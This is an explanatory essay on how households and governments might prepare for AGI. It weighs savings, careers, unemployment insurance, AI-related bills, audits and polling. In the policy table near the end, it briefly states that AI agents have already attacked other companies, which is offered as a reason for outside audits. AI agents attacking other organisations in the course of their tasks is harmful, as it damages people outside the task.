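Todd argues for acquiring citizenship because a country made rich by AI will share the wealth with its citizens. He thought it would take five to seven years to become eligible in the United States, so someone who moves in 2026 would be too late if Altman or Amodei is right about the date. Moving helps only if AGI arrives after the person qualifies and the country then shares its wealth with citizens but not with other residents. Todd told the podcast that he wasn't moving himself, because it was too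 much of a sacrifice. Applying makes much more sense for an immigrant who already qualifies, since the application costs little and citizenship has other benefits.

### Should a student leave university?

Suppose a student halfway through a degree would gain $100,000 by leaving, from saved fees and two years of wages. Finishing the degree would raise her later earnings by $200,000, or by nothing if AI makes it worthless. She gains the $100,000 either way, so leaving pays if the chance that the degree becomes worthless is above 50%. If the degree would raise her earnings by $300,000 instead, that chance must be above 67%.

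That condition is hard to meet, because AI has to destroy the degree's whole advantage almost as soon as she graduates. Bank tellers show how slowly this can happen. According to Todd, whom Qureshi (2026) interviewed about his new careers book, cash machines halved the staff each branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to open, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when people began banking on their phones. A teller who quit as soon as the machines arrived would have left far too early, like the students Hinton warned away from radiology.

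Todd also advises students who could become consultants against retraining as plumbers. Consultants earn much more today, so even if their pay falls and plumbers' pay rises, it may be a long time before plumbers earn more. He suggests these students look for office work that involves more management, social skill or messy judgement. He thinks AI strengthens the case for a trade for someone who was already undecided between that and college. This seems right, and it treats AI as a tiebreaker instead of a reason to abandon a good plan. A student who is still tempted to leave could ask about a leave of absence, which would let her try working for a year without giving up her place.

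Most people seem to have reached a similar conclusion on their own. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI, gave some respondents information about automation. This raised the likelihood that firms planned more staff training from 76% to about 81%. Most respondents still avoided drastic career changes and preferred to learn new skills and tools within their own field.

### Save more, or spend now?

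Some people who expect AGI soon see no point in saving for retirement, but for opposite reasons. Elon Musk says saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years "won't matter" because he expects AI and robots to give everyone whatever they want. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute isn't saving because "I just don't expect the world to be around," as he told The Atlantic (Tangermann, *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*).

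Levin combines the two arguments. He puts the chance of AGI at over 50% before 2030 and over 80% before 2037, and thinks it will probably turn out very well or very badly. Money saved today will add little if AGI brings abundance, and the saver may be dead if it goes badly. So he tells readers to take the family trip to Italy now, and says that people in their thirties or younger are usually better off spending a dollar today than after 2050. He still endorses some emergency savings and doesn't recommend running up credit card debt.

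Todd also expects AGI soon, yet he tells people to save as much as they can. He thinks building AI and robots will require so much investment that the returns to savers could be enormous. Money may also buy things nobody can buy now, such as a longer life, and things that will stay scarce, such as land. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* takes a similar view, but it doesn't predict that people without capital will go hungry, since it argues that governments, or a small fraction of the new fortunes, could end material poverty.

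These people agree that AGI is near but disagree about what money will be worth afterwards. Abundance and extinction both make savings useless. In a third future, people lose their wages to AI and get no other income, so savings become more valuable than ever. Levin gives this third future little weight in his advice about Italy, while Todd gives it a lot. A forecast of AGI in 2029 is therefore almost no help to a family deciding whether to save or spend.

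A simple calculation shows how far a family should go. Suppose a worker earns the same income for 40 years and then lives for 20 more without working. Ignore interest, and assume that each doubling of her yearly spending improves her life by the same amount. If *q* is the chance that her savings will still be useful when she retires, she should save this share of her income:

*s* = *q*/(2 + *q*).

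If she is certain to need the money, she saves a third of her income, which lets her spend the same amount every year. If there is a 50% chance that AGI makes her savings useless, she should still save a fifth. Even at 90%, she should save about 5%, because an old age with no money would be far worse than forty slightly less comfortable years. She should save more if she also fears that AI will take her wages before she retires.

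So someone with Levin's probabilities can reasonably take the trip to Italy, but not cancel her pension. Mowshowitz notes that RAND staff who planned for nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s were said not to pay into their retirement accounts, because they did not expect to live long enough to need them. The danger was real, but those who survived it still needed money in old age.

Retirement money is also easier to reach than many people think. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman explains that Americans with a Roth 401(k), a common workplace account, can move the money to another account when they leave the job and then withdraw what they paid in without tax or penalty. Early withdrawals from other types of account usually incur income tax and a 10% penalty, but an employer's contribution can more than make up for both. Suppose a worker puts in $1,000 before tax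 and her employer adds $500. If she empties the account early, pays the penalty and is taxed at 22%, she keeps $1,020, compared with $780 if she had taken the $1,000 as salary.

One reason to save works only if other people don't act on it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI replaces all human labour and households receive a share of the AI workers' income according to their wealth. In the main case, a household that is 10% richer when AI arrives gets 10% more of that income. Every household then has a reason to save more than its neighbours, but if they all do so, they all cut their spending and none gains a larger share. In the model, this competition pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Actual rates are far lower than that, so few savers can be competing in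 this way yet.

### February 2020 and the year 2000

Shumer opens his essay in February 2020, when only a few people were worried about the coronavirus. They were right, but the comparison with AI supports some kinds of preparation much better than others.

A family that bought two extra weeks of food that month spent perhaps $200 and could eat the food whatever happened, so the purchase was a no-regret step. Waiting was also risky, because the shops might run short. Todd moved to the countryside in time and says the move made the following year much more pleasant. He wishes his organisation had published its pandemic advice a week sooner.

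Large financial decisions were harder, even for people who had understood the virus. American shares fell by about a third between 19 February and 23 March 2020, then passed their old peak in August. Someone who was right about the pandemic but sold in late March, when the danger was most obvious, and stayed out of the market would have lost a great deal of money.

In February 2020 the mechanism was also known, the count of infections was doubling every few days, and people could see in Wuhan what an outbreak did. People who worried learned within weeks whether they were right. With AGI, a household may have to live with its preparations for ten or twenty years before it finds out. Extra food is a small expense over three weeks, but nobody can put normal life on hold for twenty years without giving up a lot. The closest AI equivalent to Wuhan is the software industry, where the evidence on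 jobs is still mixed.

The year 2000 problem is the sceptics' favourite comparison. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900, causing banks, power stations and payrolls to fail. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

This doesn't show that the alarm was false. Programmers found and fixed many real faults, and a successful repair looks the same afterwards as an unnecessary one. But some countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, so part of the money was probably wasted. Anyone who cites the quiet New Year as proof that warnings about technology are hype has to explain what would have happened without the repairs.

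Y2K engineers had a great advantage over people preparing for AGI because they knew the date and which lines of code to check. They could not wait for a trigger, since the first clear sign of trouble would have been the failure itself. Households had less to do. A family that set aside three days of food, water and cash had lost nothing by 2 January. Selling the house and moving to a remote cabin would not have helped repair the bank's computers, and it was hard to reverse.

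In both cases, the cheap, reversible steps made sense whether or not disaster came, but the value of the expensive ones depended on details that even well-informed people got wrong.

### Does a large enough danger justify anything?

The break-even rule seems to have a serious flaw. The loss *L* is in the denominator, so anyone can make the break-even probability as low as they like by describing a bigger loss. If a $1,000 course would save someone from losing $10 million, it breaks even at a probability of one in ten thousand, and hardly anyone can be sure that the chance of disaster is lower than that.

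Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to bet on God. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet in exchange for a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet.

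The first thing to check is *r*, the share of the loss that the step would prevent. A ChatGPT subscription would prevent none of the loss from human extinction, so the size of that loss is no reason to subscribe. Todd makes a related point when he advises people to focus on the futures where their own actions make a difference. If a seller raises *L* without explaining how his product reduces it, the buyer has no reason to think *rL* has risen.

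She should also consider what else she would have to buy on the same reasoning. If a hundred people each offer a $1,000 product against a different $10 million disaster, and the same argument obliges her to buy every one, she will spend $100,000. Some of those purchases could leave her worse off in a disaster because she would have no savings. Describing a disaster takes no effort, so the listener should demand more evidence as the claim gets larger.

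But not every warning about AI is a mugging, because a mugging relies on a tiny probability, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 isn't tiny. A house has far less than a 1% chance of burning down this year, and its owner is still sensible to insure it, because she knows roughly how often houses burn, how much she would lose and what the insurer would pay. Someone who prepares for AI has worse estimates of all three. Preparing can still be sensible, but the poor estimates are a reason to prefer steps that take little money or effort.

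Some sales pitches do deserve the suspicion. *Pascal's wager for AI* announces its author's new agency, which will automate customers' tedious work. He presents his moves as preparation for two scenarios, one where AI becomes superintelligent and benevolent and one where it may not but still disrupts jobs. The agency may well be good, but the two scenarios leave out an ordinary future in which the automation saves a customer less than the agency charges. A customer needs to know how likely that is before signing.

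## What should governments and professions do, and can urgency do harm?

Unlike households, governments can repair the unemployment system and make Anthropic share its data, but they seldom do either quickly. In 1980 a bipartisan national commission recommended repairs to American unemployment insurance, and another made similar recommendations in 1996. Congress has still not passed a bill that would adopt most of these recommendations, as Evermore (2026) points out in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers.

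This slowness makes waiting more dangerous for a government than for a household. A worker who needs eight months to retrain can watch for warning signs and still act in time, but a legislature that needs years to pass a law may have to start before any appear.

Governments can also pool risk. Suppose 1,000 workers each have a 2% chance of losing $60,000 of income. A worker on her own would need $60,000 in savings to cover that loss. If the workers share the risk, they can expect 20 losses, which would cost each of them $1,200. But many workers could lose their jobs to AI at once. If 200 did, the losses would come to $12 million, and the group's payments would cover only a tenth of that. A private insurer would go bankrupt, but a government can borrow the rest and repay it over decades.

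### Help for people who lose their jobs

During the pandemic, a weak unemployment benefits system had to cope with sudden mass unemployment. In spring 2020, new American claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. The previous record, from 1982, was 695,000. Congress quickly covered more people, paid them for longer and added $600 a week. These programmes paid $850 billion to 53 million people, and Evermore calls them remarkably successful.

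But nearly every state's computer system crashed in April, and by May criminal gangs were flooding the states with false claims. Some states paused all payments while they tried to keep the gangs out. In August President Trump announced a further weekly payment, but the money for it ran out on 5 September, before half the states had started paying it.

The system also reaches few of the unemployed. *AI layoffs are coming* by Munis (2026) reports that nearly 75% of them don't apply for benefits. Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*, an advocacy piece, says only about one in four receive them, and mostly blames rules that exclude part-time and contract workers. If so, paying benefits for longer would not help most unemployed people unless Congress also changed who qualifies.

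Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 October 2026 that would tie unemployment benefits to the state of the economy. If unemployment reached 8.5%, people could claim for 52 weeks instead of the usual maximum of 26, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Such a trigger lets Congress debate the terms before a crisis instead of during one. Anthropic (2026) also recommends automatic extensions in its *Economic Policy Framework*, because the triggers in an existing programme from 1970 can take effect late and vary between states.

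Unemployment is an imprecise trigger, however. The American rate was 4.2% in June, so it would have to double before Wyden's 52 weeks applied. The rate also misses many of the young people whom firms didn't hire, since those who take other work don't count as unemployed. Those who have never worked usually can't claim unemployment insurance either. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for new workers who have searched for a job without success, but only if unemployment reaches around 10%.

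Two other Democratic bills would tax AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly's, introduced in September, would tax digital advertising, AI use and excess profits, and put the money in a fund that could retrain displaced workers. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer and a supporter quoted in Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), says he built internet platforms early in his career and saw policy come years after the consequences. The House bill described in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) would tax large AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment, and use the money for public jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

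Under Casar's bill, a banking crisis would raise the tax on AI companies even if they had nothing to do with it. That is unfair to them, but it means nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. American workers who lost their jobs to imports could get special help only if the government accepted that trade was to blame. OnLabor argues that this help should be the minimum for people displaced by AI, but Evermore cites research suggesting that the programme is inadequate. Proving the cause would be harder with AI, since a firm can leave a vacancy unfilled without saying why.

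Wage insurance would help people who find new work at lower pay. For example, a bookkeeper who loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $44,000 might receive half the difference for two years. Anthropic cites American evidence that such payments get people back to work and cover their own cost through extra income tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

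None of these measures is law. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper relaying a New York Times report, says that Republicans have largely followed Trump's hands-off approach to AI and that even bipartisan proposals on AI and jobs have stalled.

### Training

The AI Workforce Training Act would refund part of what firms spend teaching staff to use, manage or build AI. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 13 February 2026. According to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*, a firm could deduct 30% of the cost from its taxes, up to $2,500 per employee a year. In May the bill was still in committee with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's *AI Workforce Training Act*.

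Such a credit also pays for training that firms would have bought anyway. Suppose a firm would spend $160,000 on AI courses without the credit and $200,000 with it. The government gives up $60,000 in tax to get $40,000 of extra training.

Sen. Mark Warner (2025) makes a better argument for a broader credit, which is that the American tax code rewards companies for buying machines and software much more than for investing in people. This would be a reason to change the code even if AGI never arrived, but not to limit the credit to AI skills, some of which may soon be out of date.

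Anthropic finds mixed evidence for traditional government retraining, but significant income gains from shorter programmes that employers help run. A June 2026 proposal described in ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026) is closer to the second approach because it supports partnerships between employers and colleges. Evermore would rather rebuild the Employment Service, a public agency that matches people with jobs, than enrol huge numbers of workers in long courses.

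Universities can act without Congress. Ohio State University announced in June 2025 that, starting with the class of 2029, every undergraduate would learn to use AI in their own field. Those students haven't graduated, so nobody knows yet whether the courses will help them find work. Lessons in a particular chatbot will soon be out of date, but an accounting student who learns to find errors in a tax return prepared by AI also has to learn tax.

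### Layoff data and audits

California has already adopted one of the cheaper measures. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) describes monthly figures on unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI. *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026), by the California Policy Lab researchers behind the tracker, acknowledges that exposure is only an indirect proxy for AI use. The tracker also can't count people who never file a claim, including most graduates looking for a first job.

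Warner and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter, but it has stalled. A later Senate bill would instead collect data from companies that volunteer them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Volunteers are a poor sample, because companies that are replacing many of their workers have a good reason not to take part.

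Compulsory reports can mislead too. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* (2026) describes a New Jersey bill that would require 90 days' notice when a firm lays off more than 25 people because of AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 per affected worker. A company that would tell investors its layoffs were due to AI might then tell the state they were due to weak sales. Payroll records don't give a reason for a layoff, but they are harder to distort.

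Information about the AI systems themselves is even harder for the public to get. Anthropic was free to withhold METR's full report from a British parliamentary committee, but a law could require companies to disclose such evidence to a regulator in confidence. In June 2026, members of both parties published a draft bill that would make large developers report critical safety incidents to the US government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The bill would also stop states from writing their own laws on developing the most advanced models, which could leave the public less protected if the federal rules are weak.

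Outside audits are still mostly a promise. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on what the auditors can see and what they are free to publish. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show why the freedom to publish matters.

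### Does urgency do harm?

Critics say that warnings of imminent AGI distract from the harm AI does now. *AGI Hype*, a forum post, argues that this benefits the industry, because if governments write rules for AGI and it never comes, companies can sell ordinary AI with few restrictions.

Some of the present harms are well documented. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, describes a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. His examples include an algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands for fraud and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI. He wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the risks its products pose to people who aren't its shareholders.

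But the existence of these harms doesn't show that talk of AGI makes people ignore them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. It's plausible that talk of AGI distracts legislators, who have limited time and have to choose which bills to work on, but this remains conjecture.

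In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people outside the companies who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. He says their claims that language models were about to change the world gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on these models. He thinks this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, was so aggressive when Anthropic refused to let him use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He also blames the warnings for an exaggerated race with China.

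Marcus offers no measurements, and most of these events have other possible causes. Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use Claude for work, and the Pentagon could want a surveillance tool even if AGI were 50 years away. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears China will gain an advantage. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so the people Marcus blames have hardly persuaded him.

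Marcus could answer that Trump accepted their claim that AI will be immensely powerful but ignored their warning about its danger. A commenter on *AGI Hype*, on the other side of the debate, makes the same complaint. The commenter believes that AGI is near and that people should therefore stop building it, but finds that policymakers and funders ignore everything after "therefore." If this is common, even an accurate warning can speed up the race. Records of what officials read before they decided on chip exports or military contracts would be a good test of this, but Marcus doesn't cite any.

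He doesn't oppose preparing. He says that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot" of time to make AI safe.

The evidence for the other alleged harms is thinner:

- **Hurried purchasing.** Maruccia, in *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is*, mentions a study in which companies that had laid people off because of AI began rehiring them when the technology disappointed. This shows that some firms moved too soon, but they may have been copying competitors or cutting costs without giving AGI a thought.
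- **Abandoned careers.** Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but nobody has shown how many students followed it. Polls don't even agree on whether the young are more worried about jobs than their elders. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic, while CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely to expect job losses.
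- **Lost credibility.** Marcus fears that nobody will listen when AGI really is close, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. This hasn't obviously happened yet, since the American public has become more worried about AI even though several early dates have passed.

### What the public believes

In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll of American adults, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers. The Pulse of NH reports that in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from the same month, 65% saw a "high risk" that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

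People can believe these warnings without trusting the companies that make them. In an Anthropic survey cited in Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, just 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is built and used. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want such a low figure. When CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults on 13–15 May why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities named gaining power and replacing human workers. Someone who thinks a company wants to replace workers will easily believe its forecast that it will replace them.

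In the same poll, two-thirds thought government policy "certainly or probably" would not make sure people use AI appropriately. CBS News and YouGov polled another 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that these respondents tended to doubt the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

These results don't show whether people believe that AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2028. YouGov (2026) found in its poll of 13–16 February that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, but a general question about trust is a poor substitute, because someone can distrust a chatbot's answers and still expect a later model to replace them at work.

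There is less evidence on whether people feel prepared. The polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 American adults answer open questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April. It concluded in *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) that AI is changing life faster than "most people feel prepared for", but this is the firm's own summary and has no percentage attached. In Quinnipiac's March poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which suggests that many people hadn't planned for it.

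Americans' views of AI aren't typical of the world. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that distrust of the main AI brands is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries, and that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini has risen in nearly all the other countries it surveyed.

### Policies for both futures

*AGI Hype* argues against basing policy only on what the industry says, though it doesn't say that AGI is far away. It recommends that governments consult the whole field and divide their effort between near and distant risks. A commenter replies that it would be a serious mistake to choose policies on the assumption that AGI is very unlikely. The two positions are compatible, because a government can ask how each measure would perform whether or not AGI arrives soon.

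| Measure | If AGI is decades away | If AGI is a few years away |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing unemployment insurance | Worth having, because there will be recessions anyway | Helps at first, but can't replace wages permanently |
| Longer benefits triggered by unemployment | Worth having, and costs little in normal times | Helps, but may start late and miss new graduates |
| Wage insurance | Worth a trial, given the mixed results abroad | Little use if there are few jobs to take |
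| Tax credit for AI training | Doubtful, unless most of the training is extra | Doubtful, because the skills may date quickly |
| AI lessons in every degree | Worth having if students learn to check the results | May help for only a few years |
| Better data on jobs | Worth having, and cheap | Gives some early warning |
| Outside audits of developers | Worth having, because today's agents have already attacked other companies | Most valuable here, if the auditors can see unreleased models |

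The first row has a limit that its supporters sometimes overlook. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that unemployment insurance was built to replace income temporarily, not to help the economy adjust to a lasting change in the kinds of work people do. Anthropic says that if AI replaced human labour in general, even retraining and job matching together might not restore full employment. It adds that some measures meant for a short shock could then make matters worse by tying income more closely to having a job.

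The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns against elaborate schemes. It cites economists who found that industrial robots lowered American employment between 1990 and 2007, yet there was no mass unemployment, because on average people found other jobs. That is a good reason not to rebuild the welfare state around a forecast, but a weak argument against simple measures such as repairing computers that failed in 2020 or collecting better statistics.

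A government can prepare for a severe shock without paying for it in advance. It could pass Wyden's trigger now and spend nothing extra unless unemployment rose. Kelly's taxes, however, would apply even if AI never displaced anyone. His bill could still be a good idea for other reasons, but its supporters would have to defend taxing advertising and excess profits in a normal economy.

Waiting for proof also harms people, usually those with little money. In 2020, unemployment claimants without savings had to wait while states repaired their systems, and Congress then let the extra $600 a week expire in July while it argued about a replacement. Later, some states told people who had been paid correctly to return money because the states had failed to ask a question on a form. The reforms that commissions recommended in 1980 and 1996 would have helped these claimants, though neither commission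 knew a pandemic was coming.
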